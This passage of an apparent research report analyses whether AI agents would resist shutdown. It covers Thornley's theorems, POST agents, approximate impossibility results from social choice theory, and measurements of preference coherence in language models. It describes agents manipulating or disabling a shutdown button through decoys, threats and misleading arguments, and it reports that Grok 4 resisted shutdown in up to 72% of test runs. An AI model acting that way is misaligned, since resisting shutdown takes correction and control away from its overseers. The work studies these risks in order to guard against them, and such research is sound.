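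The threshold is the cost of resisting divided by the increase in the chance of a longer life. For any fixed cost above zero, an agent with a small enough leftover preference will still always allow shutdown, so the gap doesn't have to be exact. The commenter is right if resisting costs nothing, since any leftover preference is then enough to make the agent resist. For an exact POST agent, a tiny cost satisfies ReSIC as well as a large one does, but for an approximate POST agent, the size of the cost determines how much error is safe.

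### Money pumps and resolute choice

An agent that starts with gaps might also get rid of them. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued that agents with incomplete preferences are vulnerable to money pumps. Suppose a POST agent has the long trajectory with 4 facts, and a trader offers to swap it for the short one with 3. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept. The trader then offers the long one with 3 facts, and the agent may accept again, which leaves it with one fact fewer at the same length. An agent that foresaw this could protect itself by completing its preferences, but the Second Theorem would then apply to it.

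Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself through *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and sticking to it. If it plans never to end up with an option worse than one it could have kept, it can accept the first trade and refuse the second. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because the agent's choice between two options then depends on what happened earlier. Thornley answers that, for building a safe agent, all that matters is whether developers can train agents to choose this way.

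Wentworth raises a harder version of the problem, known as *trammelling*. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the button is pressed, a 10% chance that it stays unpressed and the result is good, and a 40% chance that it stays unpressed and the result is poor. The agent could commit in advance to causing some presses and preventing others, so that the good result becomes 40% likely and the poor one 10%. The agent sees this as an improvement because a press is still 50% likely, but it now controls when presses happen.

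In the comments on Wentworth's post, Thornley replies that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but can't reverse an existing preference. If resisting shutdown leaves a neutral agent worse off at every trajectory length, the agent already prefers to allow shutdown. In his earlier account, Thornley concedes that an agent facing a wide enough range of choices would eventually behave as if its preferences were complete. He also points out that agents have a reason to protect their preferences but no similar reason to protect their gaps. A neutral agent might still leave a gap alone, because removing it would use up resources and bring no benefit at any given length.

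An example in Thornley shows that an exactly neutral agent can still interfere with shutdown by managing the news, the problem that also made Armstrong's design fail. A money-making agent is waiting for a coin toss. If the coin lands one way, the agent will live a full life and make $2. If it lands the other way, the agent would make $5 over a full life, but it has an 80% chance of shutting down early with $2. Before the toss, it can build a robot that reduces this chance to 20%.

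Early shutdown gives $2 with or without the robot, but the robot raises the average over full lives from $2.50 to $3.33, because more of those lives now bring in $5. If building the robot is free, Neutrality requires the agent to build it. If it costs $1, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ does not build it. The break-even cost is about 42 cents by this report's calculation, which assumes that a dollar counts equally in short and full lives. Below that, the agent builds the robot in the cheapest way available, which Thornley expects to be obvious enough for its overseers to notice and shut the agent down.

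## Costs, noisy choice and repeated opportunities

The Third Theorem concerns agents that manipulate the shutdown button even though doing so takes time and energy, which a developer might hope would deter them.

### Minimal Patience and the proof

Thornley assumes very little about patience. Take a trajectory in which the agent achieves an amount i at some timestep and j at a later one. *Minimal Patience* requires that, for at least one such trajectory and some positive amount e,

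- the agent would accept e less at the earlier timestep in return for ke more at the later one, for some number k, and
- the agent would refuse e more at the earlier timestep if that meant le less at the later one, for some number l.

An agent that fails this condition always chooses whatever is best at the next timestep, and Thornley doubts it would be very useful.

Call the original trajectory Continue. Stop is the same trajectory, except that it ends in shutdown at the point where j would have come. Completeness leaves three possibilities:

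1. The agent prefers Continue to Stop. By Minimal Patience, it prefers losing e early and gaining ke later to Continue, so by Transitivity it prefers that to Stop as well. It would give up e to prevent the shutdown.
2. The agent prefers Stop to Continue. It also prefers Continue to gaining e early and losing le later, so it prefers Stop to that. It would forgo e to bring the shutdown about.
3. The agent is indifferent between the two. Both conclusions then follow.

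Thornley's agent that gives up 50 facts now to find 101 later is an example of the third possibility. Continue gives the agent 50 facts and then an empty timestep, while Stop gives it 50 facts and then shutdown. Here e is 50 and k is 2.02.

### Adding a gap between shorter and longer lives

An agent with a preferential gap between Continue and Stop fits none of the three possibilities, so the proof does not cover it. How much this matters depends on the gap's width. In a relaxation worked out here, the agent is perfectly patient, so it ranks trajectories of the same length by their total number of facts. It prefers a longer life to a shorter one only if the longer one yields more than w extra facts, so the gap has a limited width, w.

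In Thornley's example, the agent gives up 50 facts now for a longer life that yields 51 more facts in total. With w = 20, it still does so. With w = 60, it has no preference, but the result holds again once the later gain exceeds 110 facts. In general, the agent will give up any number of facts below J − w now to get J facts later.

| Gap width w | Most facts given up for 101 later | Most facts given up for 1,000 later |
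|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 999 |
| 20 | 80 | 979 |
| 60 | 40 | 939 |
| 100 | 0 | 899 |

The theorem weakens gradually here, since the most the agent will give up falls by only w. A gap of 60 reduces that amount by 59% when the later gain is 101 facts, but by only 6% when it is 1,000.

A trained aversion to touching the button enters the sum in the same way. If the agent dislikes manipulation as much as losing 500 facts, and w is 60, it will not manipulate the button to gain 101 later facts, but it will give up as many as 439 facts to manipulate it and gain 1,000 later ones. This illustrates Thornley's worry that such an aversion may be too weak when the stakes are high.

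Impatience also reduces how much the agent will give up, but makes it less useful. Suppose the agent multiplies the value of facts by γ for each timestep it has to wait. It refuses to give up 50 facts for 101 only if γ is below about 0.495. With γ that low, it also refuses the trade between two trajectories of the same length, and Thornley treats accepting that trade as a low standard of usefulness. The gap does not affect such trades.

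The gap also causes losses. Thorstad illustrates his objection to agents with unlimited gaps with a small grid on which the agent collects coins and can extend its life from two timesteps to five. A neutral agent picks one of the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer life offers, so its loss has no upper limit. An agent with a gap of width w loses at most w coins by picking the shorter life, and the gap lowers its willingness to pay by the same amount.

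### When the agent sometimes picks the worse option

All of this still relies on Thornley's assumption that an agent never chooses an action if it prefers another available one. A common way to relax the assumption is the *logit rule*, under which an action's probability is proportional to e^(βV), where V is the action's value to the agent and β is the agent's sensitivity to value. When choosing between two actions that differ in value by Δ, the agent picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)).

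Suppose values run from 0 for the worst trajectory to 1 for the best, and Prevent is better than Leave by 0.05. An agent with a sensitivity of 10 picks Prevent over Leave about 62% of the time, whereas under the First Theorem it would do so with certainty. The table gives the probability of choosing Prevent in other cases.

| Difference in value Δ | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 52.5% | 73.1% |
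| 0.05 | 51.2% | 62.2% | 99.3% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 99.3% | almost 100% |

For any fixed difference, the probability that the agent chooses Prevent approaches 1 as the agent becomes more sensitive. But at any fixed sensitivity, the agent chooses almost at random when the difference is small enough, so the theorem no longer holds "however slight the preference". Errors in Independence can shrink the difference further. With ε = 0.02, the error bound for the First Theorem allows a difference of 0.05 to shrink to just over 0.01, which lowers the probability of Prevent to 52.5%.

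A tilt is also hard to detect. By a standard sample-size formula, an evaluator needs about 130 trials to have an 80% chance of telling a 62% tilt from an even split at the 5% significance level, and about 3,100 trials for a 52.5% tilt.

Noise can reduce safety as well as improve it. If Cause is worse than Leave by another 0.05, the agent with a sensitivity of 10 picks Prevent 50.6% of the time, Leave 30.7% and Cause 18.6%, so it sometimes causes a press it would rather avoid. An agent that is indifferent among the three actions interferes two thirds of the time.

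Noise also weakens the protection that small costs give. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers an agent whose reward for shutting down equals the reward it would otherwise expect from then on. If avoiding the button has a slight cost, the agent allows shutdown. But if it can reuse the button's hardware for something else, the slight benefit gives it a reason to avoid the button. A logit agent responds less sharply to small costs and benefits. With a sensitivity of 10 and a cost of 0.05, it still avoids the button 38% of the time. Reducing that to 0.1% would require a cost of about 0.69, more than two thirds of the difference in utility between the agent's worst and best trajectories.

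Another line of work derives a tendency to stay on without assuming that agents choose well. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to three outcomes in all six possible orders and compares a pair of outcomes with the third. In four of the six orders, a logit agent with a sensitivity of 1 chooses from the pair at least 99% of the time. An agent that always picks the worst outcome also chooses from the pair in four of the six. If staying on keeps two outcomes within reach and shutting down leaves one, most assignments of utility lead agents to stay on, even agents that choose badly. However, this result counts possible goals and doesn't establish how likely training is to produce any of them.

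### Small chances over many opportunities

A deployed agent may get many opportunities to interfere, so even a small probability of interfering at each one can add up. If it interferes with probability p at each of n independent opportunities, the probability that it does so at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1%, this is about 1% over 10 opportunities, 9.5% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. To keep the total below 1% over 1,000 opportunities, p can be at most about one in 100,000.

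Testing can hardly establish a rate that low. An agent that never interferes in 1,000 independent tests could still have a true rate as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would have about a 95% chance of interfering at least once in the next 1,000 opportunities. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the answer can change completely without it. Each row of the table, calculated for this report, has an average interference rate of 0.1% per opportunity.

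| How the interference is distributed | Chance of at least one in 1,000 opportunities |
|---|---|
| Independent, 0.1% at every opportunity | 63.2% |
| Half of agents interfere at 0.2%, half never do | 43.2% |
| Ten tasks of 100 opportunities, with all or none in each task | 1.0% |
| One agent in 1,000 always interferes, the others never do | 0.1% |
| Every agent interferes at one particular opportunity and nowhere else | 100% |

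When failures share a cause, such as a disposition that the agent either has or lacks, they cluster, which lowers the chance of at least one failure. But the expected number of failures is still one per 1,000 opportunities in every row, so the rare agent that always interferes does so 1,000 times. If developers deploy thousands of copies of one model, the copies probably share the disposition. Concentrating the risk in particular opportunities raises the chance of at least one failure, because any agent that runs long enough will reach them.

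In the shutdown tests that Thorstad discusses, Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 2% of cases even when told that allowing it took priority over every other instruction. Over 100 independent runs, that rate would give an 87% chance of at least one failure. But Thorstad also reports that DeepMind's interpretability team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. The wording of the request is a shared cause that affects every run, so an estimate that treats the runs as independent could be far too high for one wording and far too low for another.

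The agent can also change its chance of interfering with shutdown. Thornley lists ways of interfering that training might miss, such as misleading arguments, threats, decoy buttons and getting other agents to block the real shutdown button. A patient agent may be willing to give something up to look for such methods. Its rate of interference would then rise as it found them, so a rate measured early in its deployment would underestimate the later rate.

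Nayebi proves a bound for repeated choices that does not need independence, but it covers only a few choices. The single-step bound on unsafe behaviour is Cε. For T rounds, the bound grows with the sum 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1), where γ is the weight the agent gives to the next round's reward relative to this one's. It grows because the planning error limits only the agent's discounted total reward. A failure t rounds ahead is weighted by γᵗ in that total, so the same error allows it to be 1/γᵗ times as likely.

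The theorem also requires each of the design's safety margins to exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the sum of the weights on the five utilities, with the task's weight multiplied by its maximum size. One of those margins is at most the fourth weight, and B is more than four times the fourth weight because the weights are in descending order. This report therefore derives that γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent values 101 facts at the next timestep less than it values 12 facts now, so it would fail Thornley's low standard of usefulness.

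For the weights of 10, 6, 5, 4 and 1 in the earlier example, γ must be below 1/27. With γ = 0.02 and errors of 0.002, the bound is 1.8% for one round and about 90% for two. For three rounds it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The agent may be much safer than these bounds suggest, but the theorem can't prove that it is.

### Why a good average is not an assurance

The last row of the table above is the hardest case for an evaluator, because the average rate is low but the failure is certain. Similarly, an agent with a low average rate of incoherence can still be incoherent in many of its shutdown decisions. Suppose an agent violates a coherence condition in a share η of its decisions, and a share s of its decisions concern shutdown. The share of shutdown decisions with a violation can then be as high as η/s. If η and s are both 0.1%, every shutdown decision could involve a violation.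 With s still at 0.1%, η would have to be no more than one in 100,000 to guarantee that at most 1% of shutdown decisions do.

The error bound for the First Theorem avoids this problem only because its ε limits the violation in every mixture of lotteries, including the ones that involve the button.

The same distinction affects Nayebi's guarantee. The abstract describes utilities learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorems assume a limit on the error in every possible history. A mean-squared error of 0.0001 can come from an error of 1 in one history out of 10,000 and none in the rest. If that history is the one in which the agent can disable its off-switch, the guarantee does not apply, despite the low average. Planning makes this worse, because an agent that maximises a learned utility will favour histories whose utility is overestimated.

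Evaluators can try to estimate the worst cases directly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each query produces an unwanted behaviour, then used the ten highest probabilities in a small sample to predict the highest in a much larger one. In one test, on self-preservation, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet system prompts that assigned it different jobs and personalities, then asked it questions such as whether to make changes that would temporarily shut it down.

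One method uses the highest scores in a sample of at most 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability of a misaligned action among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Across self-preservation and two other kinds of misaligned action, its average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a method that uses the mean and spread of the whole sample. In separate tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the first method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time and the second 72%.

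Jones and colleagues used synthetic multiple-choice questions and drew their test queries and simulated deployment queries from the same distribution. Their method can therefore predict how a known kind of risk grows with scale, but not what happens when an agent encounters a way of disabling its shutdown button that no test query resembles.

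## What happened to other impossibility theorems when their axioms were relaxed

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences or judgements into one. For more than twenty years, its researchers have studied what happens to the field's impossibility theorems when the axioms hold only approximately. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known of these theorems in 1951. It assumes Transitivity, among other conditions, and like the shutdown theorems it implies nothing if there is a single exception.

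### Arrow's theorem with rare cycles

Suppose n voters each rank three or more candidates without ties, and a voting rule turns their rankings into a group preference between each pair of candidates. Arrow required that this preference depend only on how the voters rank those two candidates, that the group prefer A to B if every voter does, and that the group's preferences always be transitive. He proved that only a dictatorship, which copies one voter's ranking, meets all three conditions. Majority rule can violate transitivity. If three voters rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

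The exact theorem guarantees only one such failure. With three candidates, n voters can submit 6ⁿ combinations of rankings, or *profiles*. Mossel (2009) points out in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* that if only one profile produced a cycle, a cycle would be so unlikely that "in practice Arrow's theorem does not hold". For 100 voters, the probability would be about one in 10⁷⁸.

Cycles cannot be that rare under a reasonable rule. In 2002, Gil Kalai studied rules for three candidates that place each candidate above each other one exactly half the time. He proved that if such a rule produces cycles with a probability below ε, it differs from some dictatorship in at most a fixed multiple of ε of all profiles. Mossel removed the restriction to balanced rules and to three candidates, and Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, improved the bound. If a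 rule for k candidates decides each pair separately and gives an intransitive result with a probability of at most

δ = C(ε/k²)³,

where C is a constant, then it differs from one of the exactly transitive rules in at most a share ε of profiles.

This bound does not depend on the number of voters. The distance ε grows with the cube root of δ, so making cycles a thousand times rarer reduces the guaranteed distance only tenfold. Keller shows that no bound can improve on the cube by more than logarithmic factors. He also describes C as extremely low, so the theorem shows that Arrow's conclusion weakens gradually but gives no usable figure for a real election.

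Majority rule is far from every exactly transitive rule, so it must produce cycles fairly often. With three voters and three candidates, cycles occur in 12 of the 216 profiles (5.6%) by my count, and the share approaches 8.8% as the number of voters grows. Mossel reports that majority rule has the lowest probability of a cycle among balanced rules that give no voter much influence.

Keller's bound assumes that voters choose their rankings independently and that every ranking is equally likely. Mossel also allows other distributions, as long as each ranking is exactly as likely as its reverse and has a probability of at least α. The guarantee weakens quickly as α falls. In his formula, δ = exp(−C₁/(αε^m)) with m = 3 + 1/(2α²), so m is 21 for three candidates when all rankings are equally likely, and 5,003 when the rarest ranking has a probability of 1%.

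### Which exceptions belong on the list

A rule that always places A first and chooses between B and C by majority avoids cycles without being close to a dictatorship. Mossel therefore had to find every rule that decides pairs separately and never produces a cycle. Such a rule sorts the candidates into tiers whose order never changes. In a tier of three or more, the rule always follows one voter's ranking or always reverses it, while in a tier of two it can use any method that lets either candidate win.

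In judgement aggregation, a group votes on logically connected claims. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (Nehama, 2018) gives the example of a committee that will deploy a network protocol only if it is both secure and scalable. A third of the members think it is both, a third think it is only secure, and a third think it is only scalable. Two thirds then accept each criterion, but two thirds oppose deployment. This conflict is called the *doctrinal paradox*. Apart from rules that ignore the votes on some claim, the only rules that decide each claim separately and never produce this conflict are oligarchies, which accept a claim exactly when every member of some fixed subgroup does.

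Nehama proved that nearly consistent rules must be within a distance ε of these exceptions, but only if the share of failures is at most proportional to ε⁴/n², where n is the number of voters. Going from 10 voters to 1,000 cuts the allowed share by a factor of 10,000. *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2019) removed the dependence on n for committees that use the same rule for every claim. A shutdown theorem would need a similar improvement if its error grew with the number of possible trajectories.

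An approximate theorem can be false if its list of always-consistent rules is incomplete. *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates* (Alekseev and Filmus, 2025) gives an example in which a committee votes on A, on B, and on the claim that A and B are not both true. The committee accepts A only if two chosen members both accept it, and it decides B the same way. It accepts the third claim if at least one of those two members does. The results are always consistent, but the committee uses two different rules. If it had to use one rule for all three claims, only dictatorships would always be consistent.

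However, a single rule can imitate both by counting votes. If members form their opinions on A and B at random, about 50% of a large committee will accept A, about 50% will accept B, and about 75% will accept the third claim. Suppose the rule accepts a claim with at most 60% support only if both chosen members vote yes, and accepts a claim with more support if either of them does. This rule is almost always consistent, but it differs from every dictatorship in at least a quarter of cases. Alekseev and Filmus restore the approximate theorem by allowing a separate rule for each claim, which adds the two-rule committee to the list. Their version covers any set of yes-or-no questions and any distribution that gives every consistent opinion a positive probability.

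A condition can also hold exactly and still barely constrain the rule. *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) considers voters who sort objects into categories so that no category is empty. Earlier authors had proved that a rule that decides each object separately, always fills every category and respects unanimous votes must be a dictatorship, up to a relabelling of the categories. One rule follows the voters when they all agree about an object and otherwise puts the object in a category fixed in advance. With 20 voters and three equally likely categories, voters agree unanimously about an object about once in 1.2 billion votes. The rule always respects unanimity and almost never leaves a category empty, yet it is far from a dictatorship.

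Filmus replaces unanimity with the requirement that the result for each object not be close to constant. Under this requirement, rules that almost always fill every category are close to dictatorships. The usefulness condition in a shutdown theorem needs the same care, because an agent that has preferences between same-length trajectories only in cases that almost never arise would technically satisfy it.

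### Manipulation and errors of limited size

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is closest in subject to the shutdown theorems because it is about incentives to manipulate. It applies to voting rules that choose one winner and allow at least three candidates to win. Unless the rule is a dictatorship, some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking.

Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, proved a lower bound on how often voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose a voting rule differs from every dictatorship, and from every rule with only two possible winners, in at least a share ε of preference profiles. Then the probability that a voter gains from a random misreport, summed over all voters, is at least a constant times ε⁶.

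Their proof carries an error through several results in turn. If misreporting rarely helps, the choice between two candidates depends little on the third. This dependence is at most six times the sum of the voters' probabilities of gaining by misreporting. They use such a voting rule to construct one that ranks candidates and rarely produces cycles, then apply the approximate version of Arrow's theorem. A robust shutdown theorem would need a similar chain, because the First Theorem derives manipulation from preferences that the Second Theorem establishes.

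Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, proved that with n voters and k ≥ 3 candidates, the share of manipulable profiles is at least ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷k¹⁶⁶). With 10 voters, three candidates and ε = 0.1, this is about 10⁻²⁰⁰. The exact theorem gives a stronger guarantee in this case, at least one manipulable profile among about 60 million, and the approximate bound becomes stronger only at around 400 voters. Mossel and Rácz wanted a bound that shrinks polynomially and did not try to optimise the numbers in it.

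All these results limit how often a condition fails, but a version of John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem limits the size of each failure instead. Harsanyi showed that if a decision-maker and a group of individuals all maximise expected utility, and the decision-maker never goes against a unanimous preference, then the decision-maker's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, lets the decision-maker value an option that everyone weakly prefers at up to ε less than the alternative. The decision-maker's utility then lies within ε/2 of such a sum. For example, on a scale from 0 to 100, violations of up to 4 points leave the decision-maker's utility within 2 points of such a sum.

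This result doesn't need a probability distribution, because ε limits the error in every comparison, as it does in Chambers and Echenique's theorem about Independence. But everyone involved must still satisfy the expected-utility axioms exactly. If ε is as large as the decision-maker's range of utilities, the weighted sum may give every individual a weight of zero.

An impossibility result can hold in full, rather than weaken gradually, until the relaxed axiom requires nothing. *Distributed Agreement in the Arrovian Framework* (Wood, Mendes and Pulaj, 2024) drops the requirement that the group settle on one ranking. Members can end up with different rankings, as long as no two are too far apart. With three candidates, two strict rankings can disagree about at most three pairs. A dictatorship still follows if members may disagree about two of the three. If they may disagree about all three,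 the relaxed axiom requires nothing, so each member can keep their original ranking and the impossibility disappears.

### A restriction that removes the impossibility

Arrow's impossibility result also no longer holds if voters' rankings are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be placed on a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. If the options are low, medium and high tax rates, for instance, nobody ranks medium last. In the three-voter cycle, each option is last for one voter, so single-peaked rankings can't produce that cycle.

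Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority rule is transitive for any odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies this to ranking AI models by several performance metrics on a single dataset, with each metric as a voter. If the number of metrics is odd and their rankings are single-peaked, majority rule meets all of Arrow's conditions.

This doesn't contradict the approximate theorems, because single-peaked profiles are a tiny part of the uniform distribution. If 101 voters rank three options at random, the probability that all their rankings are single-peaked along a given line is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. Majority rule can therefore produce cycles in nearly 9% of all profiles but in no single-peaked ones. For a similar reason, the earlier agent that sorted trajectories into ten bands could be neutral in most of the choices it met.

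The escape has weak points of its own:

- With an even number of voters, the majority's strict preferences are still transitive but its ties may not be, according to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022).
- If voters' rankings are incomplete and could merely be filled in to make them single-peaked, cycles can return, as *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) shows.
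- One voter who doesn't fit the line can be enough. In an example constructed here, 50 voters rank the tax rates low-medium-high, 50 rank them medium-high-low, and one ranks them high-low-medium. Low beats medium by 51 to 50, medium beats high by 100 to 1, and high beats low by 51 to 50.

One voter can cause that last cycle, but only if the other 100 split almost exactly. If those 100 choose at random among the four single-peaked rankings, the probability of a cycle is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷.

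### A shutdown theorem of the same form

An approximate theorem about how often violations occur requires a measure of distance between agents, a probability distribution over choices, and a list of the agents that meet the conditions exactly. The Second Theorem has a simple version of this kind, derived in this report.

The distance between two agents can be the share of pairs of trajectories on which their preferences differ. The distribution picks three trajectories at a time, two of the same length and one of a different length. The list contains agents with complete, transitive preferences and no preference between trajectories of different lengths. By the Second Theorem, the only such agent is indifferent among all trajectories, so it is as useless as a voting rule that always gives the same result.

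To allow for errors, let s be the probability that the agent has a preference between the two same-length trajectories, and t the probability that the three trajectories violate Transitivity. Let q be the average probability that it has a preference between the odd trajectory and one of the others, and c the average probability that it has a preferential gap there. If the agent prefers one same-length trajectory to the other but is indifferent between each of them and the third, it violates Transitivity. It avoids this only if at least one of the two different-length pairs contains a preference or a gap, which has a probability of at most 2(q + c). Hence s ≤ t + 2(q + c), or

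q ≥ (s − t)/2 − c.

The table applies this to an agent with preferences in 90% of same-length pairs.

| Triples that violate Transitivity (t) | Different-length pairs with a gap (c) | Minimum share of different-length pairs with a preference (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% |
| 2% | 0 | 44% |
| 2% | 5% | 39% |
| 20% | 5% | 30% |
| 2% | 44% | no guarantee |

The conclusion weakens in proportion to both kinds of violation, and the number of trajectories has no effect. Unlike the earlier count of exceptional triples, this bound doesn't require the agent to have every same-length preference or the triples to be equally likely, but it is looser. The fact-finding agent that ranks trajectories by facts alone has preferences in 83% of different-length pairs, while the bound guarantees only 50%. No better bound holds for every distribution, though. If the three trajectories are always a long one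 with 3 facts, a long one with 2 and a short one with 3, the same agent has a preference in exactly half of the different-length pairs.

A POST agent has c = 1, so the inequality places no limit on it. Dropping Completeness makes POST agents another exact exception, and they can be both useful and neutral about shutdown. For agents with few gaps, the bound still has to be extended from trajectories to lotteries before the First Theorem can apply to the button.

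### Choices that the agent helps to select

Nehama calls the uniform distribution "certainly unrealistic", though it has some appeal in voting theory because it treats all candidates and voters alike. Other distributions can reverse a result. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) cites conditions under which the probability of the doctrinal paradox approaches 1 and others under which it approaches 0. Suppose each member of a large committee independently accepts each of two criteria with a probability of 60%, and accepts the conclusion only if both are met. Majorities will almost certainly accept each criterion, but only about 36% of members will accept the conclusion, so the paradox is nearly certain. If the probability is 80%, about 64% will accept the conclusion, so the paradox almost never occurs.

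Friedgut and colleagues note that no approximate version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem can hold for every distribution, because one can always choose a distribution that contains only profiles in which nobody gains by misreporting. Unlike the voters in these models, a deployed agent influences the distribution, because its earlier actions affect which choices it faces later.

Suppose an agent is neutral about shutdown in 99 of 100 equally likely situations and prefers to stay on in the remaining one. If it can't choose its situation, it ends up in the exception 1% of the time. If it can inspect 50 situations and pick one, and the exception is the best for its task, it ends up there 39% of the time. The inequality for q still holds under the new distribution, but the values of s, t and c that an evaluator measured beforehand may no longer be accurate.

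The proofs for voting rules also assume that many voters form their opinions independently, whereas one agent's successive choices depend on one another. A robust theorem for agents would therefore have to hold for every distribution the agent could bring about, or limit how far each choice can violate an axiom, as Nascimento does for unanimity.

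## Applying exact theorems to trained systems that are roughly coherent

Applying the bounds in the earlier sections requires measuring quantities such as how often an agent's preferences form cycles or how far it misjudges the value of a lottery. Since 2025, researchers have measured some of these quantities in trained systems, but mostly in choices unrelated to shutdown.

### Coherence in language models

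In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and fitted a utility function to the answers.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from a model that answered at random. Cycles were rarer in models that scored higher on a general knowledge test, and a single utility function predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

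Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones give similar results. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to seven recent models in four areas, such as policy proposals and lives saved in different countries. On average, the functions correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% in every case.

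These figures measure how often violations occur, but not which choices they affect. If 5.6% of an agent's choices depart from its ranking and fewer than 5.6% concern shutdown, every choice about shutdown could depart from the ranking. A cycle rate just under 1% is also too high for the general theorem about tournaments, which guarantees a nearly complete ranking only if fewer than about one triple in 1,900 is cyclic.

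Forced choices also hide preferential gaps. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A", and they count this as a 50–50 choice. Averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities predict other choices much better.

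However, an agent exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car would take $3,001 over the car. The changes in this example were $7,000 and $2,000, so the answers also fit a preferential gap several thousand dollars wide. But they rule out an unlimited gap between money and cars, which is the kind a POST agent needs between trajectories of different lengths.

The same study compared the utility each model gave to a lottery with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The average error shrank as models became more capable, including for events whose probabilities the model had to estimate itself. This is the closest existing measurement to the ε in the relaxed version of Independence. However, it is an average over lotteries, and the First Theorem's error bound requires a limit on the largest error.

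### Wording, and the step from answers to actions

The theorems' notion of a preference between lotteries doesn't apply cleanly to an agent whose preference between two options changes with how they are described. Mazeika and colleagues tested for such changes by translating their preference questions into six other languages, rephrasing them, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and placing the questions inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across all these versions.

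Those checks mostly don't change the meaning of the options. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) instead varies how the options are framed. For example, a model might choose between a treatment that saves 100 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving 300. Both save 100 people on average. If describing the first treatment differently changes the model's choice, the model is responding to the framing, since the outcomes are the same.

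Models can also be inconsistent when they estimate someone else's preferences, as the title of *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) indicates. One of its questions is what price change would make a user indifferent between two offers. If each offer has a fixed dollar value, the answers must add up. For example, if offer A needs a $10 discount to match offer B, and B needs a $5 discount to match offer C, then A needs a $15 discount to match C. HodgeRank checks for the same consistency. But the answers are guesses about a user's preferences, so they don't show how coherent the model's own preferences are.

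A stated preference may also have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman asked their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Some prompts named an outcome the model had ranked high, and others named one it had ranked low. Other language models then judged the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

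The judges chose the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to vary their effort, though. Compared with a prompt that promised nothing, a direct appeal to work hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, and a promise to fund something harmful did so only 40.5% of the time.

The theorems are about preferences that govern actions, so they do not necessarily cover an agent just because its answers are coherent. There is some evidence that answers and actions are linked when the task is to choose. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models in *Utility Engineering* named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

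That study also had a finding related to shutdown, which was that larger models had a greater dislike of futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values. The competition experiment is another reason for caution, because a model may rank an outcome low and still do nothing to avoid it.

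### Shutdown in small agents and large models

Cullen and colleagues made the most direct attempt to create a large violation of Completeness by training small POST agents in gridworlds. Thorstad reports that these agents score near the maximum for neutrality, but the score is based on entropy, so it stays high even when an agent's choices are uneven. A 60–40 split earns 0.97, a 56–44 split 0.99 and a 52–48 split 0.999.

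Random choice is also only part of what it means to lack a preference. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth says an agent lacks a preference between two options when it will not trade either for the other. Thornley replies in the comments with the hypothesis that in trained agents, as in humans, choosing randomly between two options and refusing to pay to switch between them will probably occur together. A direct test would be to charge an agent one coin for changing the length of its life and see whether it pays.

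The best-known results for large models come from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, whose experiments Thorstad describes in detail. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Grok 4 resisted in 72% of cases after an instruction to allow shutdown, and still in 67% after a clarification that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task.

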